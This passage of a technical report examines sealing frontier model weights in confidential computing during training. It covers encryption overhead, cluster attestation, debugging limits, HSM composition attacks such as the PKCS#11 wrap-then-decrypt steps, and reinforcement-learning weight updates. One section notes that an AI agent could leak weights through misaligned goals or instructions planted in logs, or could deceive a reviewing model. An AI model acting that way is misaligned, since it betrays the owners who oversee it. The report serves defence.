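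A rough estimate shows what the detour might cost. Suppose that 1,024 GPUs train 16 copies of the example model, with each copy split over 64 GPUs. Each GPU is responsible for 15.6 billion weights, whose 16-bit gradients take up 31.25 gigabytes. It exchanges them with the 15 GPUs that hold the same part of the other copies:

data sent per GPU per step = 2 × 15/16 × 31.25 GB ≈ 59 GB

| Route | Speed | Time per step |
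|---|---|---|
| RDMA over a fast network card | 50 GB/s | 1.2 s |
| Detour through both processors | 10 GB/s | 5.9 s |
| Detour, if one processor core handles both directions | 13.9 GB/s in total | 8.4 s |

The 10 gigabytes per second is the speed of the encrypted path between processor and GPU. The last row accounts for the 59 gigabytes that each GPU also receives, which the same processor core may have to handle. None of the rows includes the extra encryption for the network.

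The delay matters less when a training step takes longer. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Suppose a batch has 16 million tokens and each GPU performs 550 trillion operations per second, the speed of the protected 16-bit model in the benchmark. If the example model were dense, one step would take about 170 seconds, and the extra 4.7 seconds would add less than 3%. If it were a mixture of experts that used only 50 billion weights per token, the step would take 8.5 seconds, and the same delay would add more than 50%.

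These estimates assume that GPUs stop computing while they exchange gradients. In practice, most of the exchange can happen during the backward pass, which would hide much of the delay. Confidential mode makes this overlap harder by forcing GPUs to wait for copies, so training software would need changes like those NVIDIA describes for serving.

Traffic within each copy could be a bigger problem. Sixty-four GPUs fill eight machines, and a mixture of experts sends every token to experts on other machines at each layer. Suppose the model has 60 layers, represents each token by 7,000 16-bit numbers, and sends it to eight experts per layer. In each step, a GPU handles 15,625 tokens, whose activations travel to the experts and back in both the forward and the backward pass. If the experts are spread evenly, about 370 gigabytes per GPU leave the machine. That takes 7 seconds at 50 gigabytes per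 second but 37 seconds at 10, while the step's computation takes only 8.5 seconds. Engineers could reduce the traffic by sending tokens to fewer machines or compressing the activations, but they would have to redesign the training run around the seal.

### How many GPUs one seal can cover

The remedy for traffic within a copy is a larger group of GPUs with encrypted links. NVIDIA has enlarged that group with each recent generation:

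| Generation and mode | Largest protected group | Links between GPUs in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 GPU | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Encrypted |

The Protected PCIe mode leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted, on the assumption that links inside one server are safe. NVIDIA says in its announcement of the mode that this improves performance. The assumption is reasonable against an attacker who has only taken over the host's software, but not against one who can open the server and tap its connections.

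This mode is also awkward for long runs because it cannot change its encryption keys while the virtual machine is running. NVIDIA warns in its release notes that a skilled attacker could collect encrypted traffic and try to break it or the key. Each message also needs a number that the key has never used before, and if these run out, the application crashes. Restarting the virtual machine addresses both problems, and a training run could do this when it reloads a checkpoint.

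Encrypted training on several Blackwell GPUs is recent. In August 2025, NVIDIA still allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine on the B200. A forum user later confirmed that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption after a driver update.

NVIDIA's newest system of this kind, Vera Rubin NVL72, fills a rack and is now in full production. VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across processors, GPUs and NVLink. NVIDIA's page *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack as a single security domain that keeps models and training data isolated. One copy of the example model, split over 64 GPUs, could fit in a single rack with eight to spare. The heavy traffic between experts would then stay on encrypted links, and only the gradients and updated weights would have to travel between racks.

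In October 2026, NVIDIA also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI companies use dedicated servers at outside providers without a virtual machine, according to Sina's Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). At the same time, NVIDIA extended confidential computing to eight-GPU Rubin machines and the Grace Blackwell NVL72, an earlier rack with 72 GPUs. With bare metal, the AI company operates and verifies the servers itself and keeps the provider out. This suits companies that want to train on rented machines, but it does not seal the weights against their own administrators.

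### Whether RDMA can work inside the seal

The most likely way to restore RDMA is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), an industry standard that lets a confidential virtual machine check a device's identity and state, then allow it to read and write protected memory directly. A companion standard encrypts the connection between the virtual machine and the device inside the physical machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that both the processor and the GPU must support TDISP, and any switch between them must let the encrypted data through.

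TDISP support for the GPU would remove the bounce buffers between processor and GPU, but RDMA also needs the network card inside the protected area. Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA to become possible once a platform supports TDISP for both the GPU and the network card. The hardware and drivers for this were not yet available for the system they tested.

Even then, TDISP would protect data only within each machine. The network card would receive unencrypted gradients, so the owner would have to trust its firmware as well. The card would also have to encrypt everything it sent to the other machine, using keys that only attested cards could obtain. Network cards with built-in encryption exist, so this seems feasible, but someone has to connect these parts and test the result at full speed.

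NVIDIA's public descriptions of Vera Rubin do not make clear whether it encrypts RDMA traffic between racks. On its platform page, NVIDIA states that confidential computing covers the full rack and that InfiniBand or Ethernet connects racks, but it does not mention encrypted RDMA between them. StorageReview describes ASTRA, a feature of Rubin's BlueField-4 network processor, as a single control point for setting up and isolating large AI systems. Isolation keeps other customers' machines off the network, but the data may still be unencrypted.

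Nobody appears to have published a measurement of confidential training across several machines, with or without RDMA. The largest published tests use eight GPUs, and a frontier run may use more than a thousand times as many.

These figures do not apply to other companies' chips. Google's confidential inference on its TPU 8tx protects serving, but a training run would also have to protect the links between TPUs. Amazon's Trainium chips have their own links and network, so they would need separate tests. AMD makes GPUs and also supplies the processors in many NVIDIA-based machines. Lee and colleagues note that AMD and Intel have each proposed faster encrypted connections between their processors and other devices, which would help on the processor side.

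### Attesting a cluster whose machines keep failing

Encrypting every link would not protect the traffic from an attacker who could add his own machine to the cluster. The other machines would send it gradients and perhaps weights, encrypted under a key it was authorized to use. Every machine therefore has to prove what it is before it joins.

A server that runs alone can do this once, at startup, but a training cluster changes often. Lablup's run failed about every 56 hours on 60 working machines. At the same rate per machine, a cluster of 1,250 machines with 10,000 GPUs would fail about nine times a day. Some of these failures need a replacement machine rather than just a restart.

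Having all 1,250 machines check one another would take about 780,000 checks. A central admission service would be simpler, and replacing a machine could then work as follows:

1. The replacement starts from an approved software image. Its processor, GPUs and any switches produce signed reports of their identity, firmware and settings.
2. The admission service compares the reports with a list of approved values. It also checks that they contain a random number it has just issued, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
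3. The service gives the machine a short-lived credential for this run and cancels the failed machine's credential.
4. The machines in the new group agree on fresh keys with their neighbors and discard the old ones.
5. The key service releases the key to the latest checkpoint, and training resumes.

Changing all the keys matters because a machine that seems to have failed may still be running. An attacker could fake a failure by disconnecting a machine from the network, and that machine might still hold keys that would decrypt the group's later traffic.

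The approved list has to specify individual chips as well as types of chip. Attestation proves that a GPU is genuine and runs the expected firmware, but not where it is. A state could buy the same model of GPU, run the approved software on it, and attack the hardware in its own laboratory, which NVIDIA's seal is not meant to withstand. The owner therefore needs an inventory of every chip on the site. Technicians who replace faulty parts will have to update it, so the owner must trust or supervise them.

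The admission service has to be very reliable, because no run can restart without it. If the owner rechecks the whole cluster after each failure, the service has to handle about 10,000 GPU reports at once. A site cut off from the internet could not reach NVIDIA's remote verification service. It could use the local verifier listed in NVIDIA's release notes, but somebody would have to bring in updated lists of approved and withdrawn firmware.

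A check at startup also becomes outdated during a run of several weeks, for example when researchers discover a flaw in approved firmware. NVIDIA recommends regular attestation, and restarts from a checkpoint are a convenient time for it. Updating thousands of machines takes a while, so the attestation service may have to accept both the flawed firmware and its replacement in the meantime. The alternative is to stop the run until every machine has the update.

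A GPU can accept work without having passed attestation. In confidential mode, the driver refuses all work until its "ready" flag is set. The attestation software normally sets it, but users can also do so by hand. The admission service should therefore rely only on the signed reports.

Attestation may add little time. If it made each restart a minute longer, nine failures a day would add nine minutes of downtime, or 0.6% of the day. If operators also had to reboot the cluster after every failure, as Asad and Grunseid did between tests, the reboots could take longer than the attestation. Skipping the reboots would be risky because one slow GPU delays every other GPU in an all-reduce.

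## Debugging failed runs and changing the code

An admission service can let a replacement machine into a cluster, but engineers first have to find out which machine failed, or whether the fault was in the code. They read logs, time the steps, check the numbers in a suspect layer, and often change the program before restarting it. Much of this work does not require seeing the weights. However, engineers on a large run may also run new code on the weights every day, which is harder to reconcile with a seal.

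### How often runs fail

The best-known figures come from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade firmware or change the dataset. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the other 419, and software bugs caused 54. GPU problems caused 268 of the 419 by the paper's counts, which is 64%, although the paper gives 58.7%, apparently because of a mistake in one row of its table.

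Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, list 678 unexpected interruptions of a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Relative to the size of the cluster, failures had become rarer:

| Run | GPUs | Failures per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.8 |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.3 |
| Solar Open, from Lablup's data | 480 | 7.1 |

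The Llama 3 figure is based on an assumption of eight GPUs per server, and the Solar Open figure is based on only about two dozen failures. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes.

Software handles most failures without human help. The Llama 3 run needed significant manual work only three times. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) covers 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs. In those jobs, 33% of failures were resolved by removing a machine that an automatic check had flagged, 23% by restarting alone, and 9% by going back to earlier code.

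People also stop runs on purpose. Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 ByteDance jobs in three months, of which 9,582 were manual restarts to change code or data. They also traced the causes of 92 hangs, memory errors and invalid results in one month of large jobs. The infrastructure caused 45 and the engineers' own code caused 47, so engineers can seldom locate a fault from the symptom alone.

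### A sudden rise in the loss

In a loss spike, the loss has been falling normally, then suddenly rises and does not soon recover. The cause may be an odd batch of text, a learning rate that is too high, a bug or a faulty chip. According to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), developers at the time usually restarted runs with loss spikes by hand from the last checkpoint and took turns being on call.

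To tell these apart, an engineer needs the history of the loss and of the gradient norm, a single number for the overall size of the gradient. Similar statistics for each layer show where the trouble began. For a model with 60 layers and 20 statistics per layer, these come to 1,200 numbers, or 4.8 kilobytes per step at 32 bits each. The engineer may also want to read the text in the batch, which can be confidential but contains no weights.

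Summaries are enough for a familiar kind of spike, which engineers usually fix by returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping the suspect batches or changing a setting. But an unfamiliar bug may show up only in a quantity that nobody recorded. The engineer then has to write new code to measure it, and that code must read the weights or something computed from them.

### A chip that silently computes wrong values

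Silent data corruption is a hardware error that produces a wrong result without any warning. Memory chips can correct small errors in stored data, but not a multiplication that goes wrong inside the processor. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. One bad gradient can spread to every copy of the model when the all-reduce combines their gradients.

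In the later Meta job, 37 interruptions came from silent corruption or other numerical faults. Salpekar and colleagues traced them to seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million, and the engineers worked out which server had held them. They could have found the same fault from a list of the largest value in each block of weights, without seeing the other weights.

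In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately caused such errors by flipping bits during matrix multiplications on one GPU. Most flips did little visible damage. Flips in the backward pass could raise the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10^19, while some in the forward pass produced extreme values in the attention mechanism. Two summary statistics therefore exposed many of the harmful errors, and recomputing the last step limited the damage. But even when the loss looked normal, the faulty runs ended with different weights from the fault-free ones.

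*TrainSDC* (2026) tested automatic checks for faults on two models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The checks caught 71% of the forward-pass faults injected into one model and 63% of those injected into the other, with one false alarm in 1,628 steps. They caught only about 42% of faults that altered just ten numbers. Such checks could run inside a TEE and output only an alarm.

Once an alarm goes off, engineers have to find the faulty machine, and most of that work doesn't need the secret weights either. ByteDance has each machine run one training step on a reference model with fixed weights and fixed input, then compares the results bit by bit. If every machine passes, the engineers replay a reduced version of the real job on small groups. Suppose that there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23:

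1. The engineers divide them into six groups of four consecutive machines. The group with 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails.
2. They regroup the machines by the remainder after dividing each number by six. The group with 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails.
3. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups, so they remove it.

Engineers need only a pass or fail from each group. Wan and colleagues needed this replay for 1.23% of failures. The reference test can miss faults that depend on particular data or conditions, and the team once spent more than eight hours on stress tests before finding a faulty GPU.

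### A slow machine that delays the others

A slow machine may produce correct results and still hold up thousands of others in every all-reduce. The whole cluster then looks slow, so the average speed does not show which machine is responsible. Salpekar and colleagues compare how long each GPU spends in the exchanges. The slow GPU usually spends the least time there, because it arrives last, when the others are already waiting.

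Their tool collects this information from each GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and finishes its analysis in under 5 seconds. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Those failures made jobs hang, so the result may not apply to slowdowns.

ByteDance's system compares stack traces, which list the functions that a program is in the middle of executing, and looks for machines that differ from the rest. Most healthy machines have identical traces. For a slowdown, the system makes the comparison five times, 10 seconds apart, and removes the group with the most outliers. A group may contain eight machines when only one or two are faulty, but removing all of them is faster than investigating.

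Neither method requires any weights, but the data they collect can be large enough to hide weights in. Meta's tool keeps up to about a megabyte per GPU, or 10 gigabytes per collection on 10,000 GPUs. An attacker who replaced all of this data with pieces of the 2-terabyte example model could carry out the whole model in 200 collections, which would take 17 to 67 minutes. The analysis should therefore run inside the sealed area and output only the name of the suspect server.

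Meta's engineers can also turn on more detailed tracing during a live run by changing a setting, without restarting the run or changing the code. Attestation at startup would not reveal this change. In a sealed cluster, reviewers would have to approve every such setting in advance, along with what it can output.

### What protected mode switches off

NVIDIA's confidential mode disables or restricts several tools that engineers use to see what a GPU is doing. The table combines accounts by Nertney and Mandakolathur and by Asad and Grunseid.

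| Tool | Normal use | In confidential mode | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Measuring how the parts of a GPU behave under load | Off | The counters, in a separate developer mode |
| JTAG | Debugging the hardware through a dedicated connection | Off | Basic reports on the card's health |
| Kernel tracing | Recording which GPU programs run and for how long | Disables itself | Tracing of calls made by the processor |
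| Event timing | Timing a stretch of work on the GPU | Unreliable, sometimes negative | The GPU's global timer, or an ordinary clock |

The restrictions are deliberate, because somebody who can measure a program's timing and hardware use very precisely may be able to infer something about the data it is processing. Attackers have long used such side channels against cryptographic software.

These losses matter less for finding a broken machine than for making a run faster. Engineers can identify a GPU that lags behind the others with an ordinary clock, but they cannot use one to work out why an operation takes 10 microseconds too long. Wan and colleagues describe two production jobs on 9,600 GPUs whose engineers kept improving the code during training, which raised speed 1.25-fold for a dense model and 1.58-fold for a mixture of experts.

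NVIDIA's developer mode, CC-DevTools, keeps the encryption and bounce buffers but unblocks the performance counters, so an engineer can tune a program under nearly the same conditions as in production. Using it on real weights would reopen the side channel to anyone with access to the counters, including the insiders whom the seal should keep out. The counters do not output weights directly, and it is unclear how much an attacker could learn from them. But NVIDIA designed its protection with the counters blocked, and an owner who gave up this protection would have to assess the remaining risk alone.

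The sensible policy is to withhold the key for the real weights from any GPU in developer mode. Engineers can profile the same program with random weights, because a dense model's speed depends little on the values of its weights. This works less well for a mixture-of-experts model, whose weights determine which experts process each token. Random weights may distribute tokens differently among the experts and hide the bottleneck the engineers are looking for.

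### Why code that can do anything can also leak

An HSM is safe to use partly because callers can request only a few operations, none of which returns the key. A training cluster isn't limited in this way. Its owner keeps running new programs on it, and each one has to read the weights to change them. If a program can compute anything from the weights and write the result anywhere, it can also write out the weights themselves.

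Encryption and attestation do not show whether a program leaks secrets, and the owner cannot fully automate that check. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever output a secret. Reviewers can still determine this for particular programs, especially short ones written to be checked.

Even a short list of operations is hard to secure. Clulow (2003) showed this for PKCS#11, the standard HSM interface described at the start. The interface let callers wrap keys and also decrypt ordinary messages. Centenaro and Focardi, in *Fixing PKCS#11 by key-diversification*, lay out the simplest attack:

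1. The attacker asks the device to create a new key that may both wrap and decrypt.
2. He asks it to wrap the secret key under the new one. The result is encrypted, so the device may release it.
3. He asks the device to decrypt that result as if it were a message. The device returns the secret key in readable form.

This is a composition attack: each request was legitimate, and the underlying cryptography was sound.

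Forbidding any key from having both permissions is not enough, because an attacker could create a key that may only wrap, use it, and then change its permission to decrypting. Designers therefore had to make such permissions permanent, but an attacker could still load the same key value into the device twice, once with each permission. Centenaro and Focardi propose using separate keys for wrapping and decrypting. An owner can also avoid the problem by marking a key non-extractable, or by allowing only trusted keys to wrap it, as the current standard permits. Working with others, Centenaro and Focardi found that many commercial devices were still poorly secured years after Clulow's paper.

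Training allows far more combinations of operations than inference. If a caller can choose from 100 operations, there are 100 million possible sequences of four. The SL5 Standard concludes that checking each operation separately is not enough, and that current AI chips have no mechanism against composition attacks.

The argument has a gap, however, because code can leak only what it can send out. An owner could in principle let an unreviewed program use the weights in any way, provided that a small, carefully reviewed program controlled every output. The small program would encrypt all checkpoints and release only brief measurements. It would rarely change, so auditing it would be much more like auditing an HSM. This would be difficult because training code runs across thousands of machines with network cards, drivers and storage systems, and the small program would have to control every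 route by which data could leave them.

### Review and signing

The most direct way to guard against arbitrary code is to inspect it before it runs. The SL5 Standard requires everything that runs on a chip holding protected weights to be tested and cryptographically signed, down to the individual operations. It also requires organizations to name the sensitive actions that need approval from two people. Near the weights, it forbids interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command and sees the result at once.

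ByteDance's mixture-of-experts job had 31 code or data updates in a month, about one per day. If two reviewers spent an hour each on every update, that would take about two hours of staff time per day, which is negligible for a run of that size. The company's whole platform had about 104 manual restarts per day. Reviewing them all this way would occupy 26 people full time, so an owner would probably have to reserve the strict rules for its most valuable models.

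The delay may also be tolerable. ByteDance already lets non-urgent changes wait for the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default, and reviewers could work during that time. Going back to code they had already approved would need no new review unless the owner had since withdrawn the approval. Delaying urgent fixes would waste more compute. ByteDance can normally install one in about a minute, whereas an hour's wait with the run stopped would waste 9,600 GPU-hours on a job of this size.

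The ban on interactive coding would probably hinder researchers the most. Someone looking for a bug may ask 20 small questions in a row, each suggested by the answer to the last. If each took half an hour to approve, an investigation that now takes minutes would take ten hours, so researchers would skip some questions.

In an hour, a reviewer can also notice a line that copies weights to an outside disk, but may not find a leak that a skilled insider has hidden in a large change. Many companies sign software and require a second person to approve changes, but there is no public account of a frontier training run in which every operation on the weights went through this kind of review.

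### Fewer operations, in a fixed order

The SL5 Standard suggests two ways to prevent composition attacks, the first of which is to use fused kernels. A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, and fusing several produces one larger program whose intermediate results a caller cannot request. Replacing 100 separate operations with five fused kernels reduces the number of four-step sequences to examine from 100 million to 625. Specialists would verify that no kernel leaks, alone or in combination.

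An owner can do this without waiting for chipmakers, but verification would slow down the changes that make training faster. ByteDance's engineers keep adding new fused kernels during a run, and its recovery system lists them among the features to remove when a restart keeps failing. Engineers already fuse kernels for speed on a large scale, but nobody seems to have reported proving that a full set of training kernels cannot leak the weights.

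The other suggestion is for the chip's firmware to enforce an approved order of operations. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, built such a system on Huawei's Ascend 910A, an AI chip that can both train and serve models. Their design trusts only the AI chip and treats the rest of the machine, including its main processor, as hostile:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the program for each operation, and computes a cryptographic tag over the programs in their proper order.
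2. The machine loads the encrypted files onto the chip and puts the operations in a queue.
3. When the machine gives the command to start, the chip cuts off the machine's access to the relevant memory.
4. The firmware compares the queue with the approved sequence and checks the tag. If somebody has added, removed or reordered an operation, it stops.
5. Only then does the chip decrypt the weights and run the model. It encrypts the result before restoring the machine's access.

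An attacker who controls the machine cannot add an operation that copies weights into the output. The chip also blocks all debugging commands, including those for inspecting memory. Dhar and colleagues measured a slowdown that was generally less than 0.1% for language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

The tests covered only inference, and the example model is about 77 times as large as the largest model tested. But a training step also repeats much the same sequence of operations each time, so the method could suit a stable run. The owner would have to prepare and approve a new sequence after each change to the code. Researchers also like to debug in a mode that executes each operation as soon as it arrives, which leaves no complete sequence to approve beforehand. If an insider can get an operation that leaks the weights into the approved sequence, the firmware will run it.

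### Stand-in models and limited answers

Engineers can avoid many of these restrictions by doing most of their debugging on a small model whose weights are not secret. They can inspect it freely, then submit only the finished fix for review. This barely slows research when the bug also appears in the small model. ByteDance's reference tests show that stand-ins are useful in production.

Small stand-in models don't work for everything. Wan and colleagues warn that some errors never appear in small tests, and that settings tuned at small scale often work poorly in a large run. A full-size stand-in with random weights would reproduce more of the problems, but it would occupy the same expensive cluster as the real model.

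For problems that occur only in the real run, the owner can provide tools that give short answers to a fixed set of questions. In the loss spike example, the layer statistics take up 4.8 kilobytes. Even an attacker who controlled every one of those numbers would need more than 400 million steps to send out the model's 2 terabytes of weights, and could extract less than 0.1% of them in 300,000 steps. Outputs this small are also easier to inspect. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) cautions that monitoring methods from ordinary corporate networks may be infeasible at the data rates of a training cluster.

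The questions need limits too, or another form of composition attack becomes possible. A tool that returns the largest value in any block of weights is harmless for a block of a million, but for a block of one it returns the weight itself. The owner should therefore set a minimum block size, consider what overlapping requests would reveal, and limit the total information released as well as the size of each answer.

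Meta's tool for finding faulty servers shows that short, automatic answers can settle one important class of problems at the scale of 32,000 GPUs. Meta built it for speed rather than secrecy, and it collects more data than a sealed version should release. Sealing would hinder research mainly on questions that nobody had foreseen, since each would need a new tool and another review.

### AI agents as engineers

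AI agents now write and debug much of the code used in training, which could make sealing easier in one respect. If an agent worked inside the sealed area and returned only a short diagnosis, fewer people would need to log in. The owner could record everything the agent did and erase its memory afterward, which is impossible with an employee. Slow approvals and narrow tools might also be less of a problem for an agent than for a researcher.

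People would still have to handle the problems that agents could not solve. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested agents on outages in software services. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 60% of attempts. In one scenario, ten models made three attempts each, and only one of the 30 attempts succeeded. Failed training runs may be easier or harder to fix than these outages, but a company that relied on agents today would probably keep some engineers with emergency access.

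An agent that can run code on the weights can leak them, just as a person with that access could. It might do so because its goals have gone wrong, or because somebody has planted instructions in a log or training text it reads. It can also try combinations of permitted operations much faster than a human attacker. Under the SL5 Standard, AI-generated research experiments run in confined environments outside the area that holds the weights, and code must still be tested and signed before it can run inside that area.

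Agents also add to the reviewers' work, because they can produce changes faster than people can read them. Another model could do the first review, but the SL5 Standard mentions that an attacker may be able to write code that deceives it. If both models came from the same developer, they might also miss the same flaws. To reduce human access without adding an equally powerful insider, an agent must work through the same limited tools as the engineers and be unable to approve its own code.

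## Reinforcement learning, where weights move between training and serving machines

During pretraining, the weights can stay in one cluster until the run ends. This is harder in reinforcement learning, because training alternates with inference, when the model generates attempts at tasks. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts inference at over 70% of the running time. Inference also works better on different hardware and with the model divided differently, so companies often run it on separate machines.

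These machines do the same work as servers for customers, but they need new weights every training step or every few steps, and some also pass the weights on to other servers.

### One cycle

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, describe the usual path from trainer to server. With training and generation on separate machines, a cycle goes roughly like this:

| Step | What the machines do | What happens to the weights |
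|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serving machines generate attempts at tasks, using tools if needed | Read from GPU memory |
| 2 | A program or another model scores the attempts | Nothing |
| 3 | Training machines compute gradients and update the master weights | Rewritten in 32 bits, then rounded to 16 |
| 4 | They assemble complete layers from pieces on different GPUs | Copied between training GPUs |
| 5 | They convert the layers to the serving software's format | Copied, and often rounded again to 8 bits |
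| 6 | They send the result to every group of serving machines | Sent over a network, sometimes with a copy left in storage |
| 7 | Each serving machine keeps the part its GPUs need | Copied through a staging buffer into GPU memory |

Some systems make further copies of the weights. *Checkpoint Engine*, software from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, holds weights in ordinary processor memory beside the serving program. Jiang and colleagues' system keeps a copy of the previous weights in the training machines' processor memory to detect what has changed. For the example model, that copy would take slightly more than 2 terabytes.

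An owner can avoid sending weights between clusters by letting the same GPUs alternate between training and generation. This would suit sealing because the weights would stay within one group of machines. But it wastes time, because some attempts take far longer than others and the GPUs must wait for the slowest. According to Hu and colleagues, many systems therefore separate training from generation so that both can run at the same time.

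### How far weights travel, and how often

Moonshot's software sends the full set of weights. In a benchmark on 256 GPUs, it took 16 seconds to update 16 copies of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with 8-bit weights. Moonshot says an update across thousands of GPUs takes about 20 seconds.

Full updates are much slower over ordinary internet connections. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, cite a run by the company Prime Intellect on machines in many locations. Sending all 62 gigabytes of a 32-billion-parameter model took 14 minutes on average.

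Several newer systems send only the weights that have changed. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a trillion-parameter model whose trainers uploaded changes to shared cloud storage after every step. Serving clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded the changes and rebuilt the weights without connecting directly to the training cluster.

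| System | Parameters | Sent per update | Time per update | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Checkpoint Engine* | 1 trillion | All weights | About 20 s | Apparently one cluster |
| Prime Intellect's run | 32 billion | All weights, 62 GB | 14 min | Many locations |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | Changes, 108 MB instead of 14 GB | Not given | Public internet |
| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | 1 trillion | Changes, "a handful of gigabytes" | Not given | US and Europe |
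| Hu and colleagues | 106 billion | Changes | 2.3 s instead of 45.6 s | One cluster, RDMA off |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1 trillion | Changes to 3–5% of weights | 2.5–5 min instead of 87.5 min | Two cloud regions |

The test with RDMA turned off is the most relevant to sealing, because confidential mode blocks RDMA to the GPU. At the speed measured in that test, a full update of the example model would take about seven minutes, not counting any time added by encryption. Hu and colleagues list a time of about one second for models of roughly a terabyte, but the largest model they timed had 106 billion parameters. Without RDMA, they project 10.5 seconds for a model with 671 billion parameters.

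The number of updates per day depends on step length. Jiang and colleagues cite a measurement for Kimi K2 in which generation took 12,202 seconds, or 87% of a step. The whole step therefore took 3.9 hours, allowing about six updates a day. At that pace, 3,000 steps would take 16 months. Microsoft AI (2026) reports runs of thousands of steps for its MAI-Thinking-1 model, so other runs probably update far more often. Finishing 3,000 steps in two months would require 50 updates a day.

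### Why so few weights change

Sending changes works because most of the optimizer's steps are too small to alter the 16-bit copy of a weight. As Miahi and Belilovsky explain, altering it takes a shift of roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, or about 0.0002 for a weight of 0.05. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so a weight in the middle of its rounding interval would need about 65 steps in the same direction.

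Hu and colleagues found that, in a 30-billion-parameter model, over 99% of values changed per step in 32 bits, 0.61% in the 16-bit format BF16, and 0.066% in 8 bits. Jiang and colleagues found that between 0.6% and 1.2% changed in the first five steps of training six models in 16 bits.

The two groups disagree on how the share changes as training goes on. Hu and colleagues saw it fall, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured about 2% in later steps on two models. The share stays small in both cases, and Miahi and Belilovsky's tests give a reason to expect this to last, since learning rates much above the usual level made reinforcement learning unstable. Pretraining uses larger steps, so the method would probably save much less there.

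### Traffic for the example model

Suppose that 64 serving groups of 16 GPUs each hold a copy of the example model. The daily traffic is

data per day = size of one update × serving groups × updates per day

A file of changes must record each changed weight's position and new value. Hu and colleagues use four bytes for the position and two for a 16-bit value. If 1% of a trillion weights change, the file is 60 gigabytes. Storing the distance from the previous change instead of the full position, and compressing the values, reduces the file to about 32 gigabytes.

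| What each group receives | Size of one update | 6 updates a day | 50 updates a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, 16-bit | 2 TB | 768 TB | 6,400 TB |
| All weights, 8-bit | 1 TB | 384 TB | 3,200 TB |
| Changes, 16-bit | 60 GB | 23 TB | 192 TB |
| Changes, 16-bit, compressed | 32 GB | 12 TB | 102 TB |
| Changes, 8-bit | 3.3 GB | 1.3 TB | 10 TB |

The last row is the least certain because it applies a figure from a much smaller model, and because 8-bit formats often store one scale factor for many weights, so a change to that factor affects all of them. Still, Cursor's "handful of gigabytes" is of the same order of magnitude. Cursor used a 4-bit format for part of its model, which may explain why its updates were so small.

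If the serving groups are at another site, a relay can reduce the traffic between the sites. Jiang and colleagues tested a relay in which one machine at the serving site receives each change and forwards it to the rest. The link between the sites then carries 32 gigabytes per update instead of 64 times as much.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* speculates that reinforcement learning could span several sites if they synchronized once a day using encrypted disks. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of 16-bit values were still the same after eight steps. At six steps a day, a day's changes to the example model would therefore take up at most about 64 gigabytes and fit on one small drive. The servers would use weights up to about six steps old, within the limit of eight that Miahi and Belilovsky cite for this kind of training, but at 50 steps a day the weights would be much too old.

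### What a stolen update is worth

Anyone who intercepts a full update has the model. A file of changes contains only about 1% of the weights, but a thief who steals one checkpoint and then records every later file of changes can maintain a bit-for-bit copy of the model for the rest of the run. A stolen copy updated with recorded gradients, by contrast, can drift from the original.

If reinforcement learning starts directly from a public model, the updates contain everything secret about the new model, and a thief who copies them doesn't need to steal a checkpoint. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, but did further pretraining before reinforcement learning, so the public weights and the updates would not have been enough to reconstruct the model.

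How a weight change is encoded also affects how much it reveals. Most of Jiang and colleagues' changes record which bits to flip, which reveals little to someone who doesn't know the old value. The rest contain the new values, as does every change the system resends after a failure. The owner should encrypt every change, since an attacker might be able to cause failures.

### Sealing the path between trainer and server

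Encryption would take little time. A full 16-bit update of the example model comes to 125 gigabytes for each GPU in a group of 16. Loading it takes 12.5 seconds at the 10 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured between processor and GPU. Fifty updates a day would take about ten minutes, or 0.7% of the day, and compressed changes would take a fraction of a second each. These times exclude the network transfer.

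The choice of memory affects transfer speed. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) report that in confidential mode, the type of processor memory that is normally fastest for transfers reached only 4 to 11 gigabytes per second, while ordinary memory reached 15. Software tuned for unsealed machines may therefore use the slower type.

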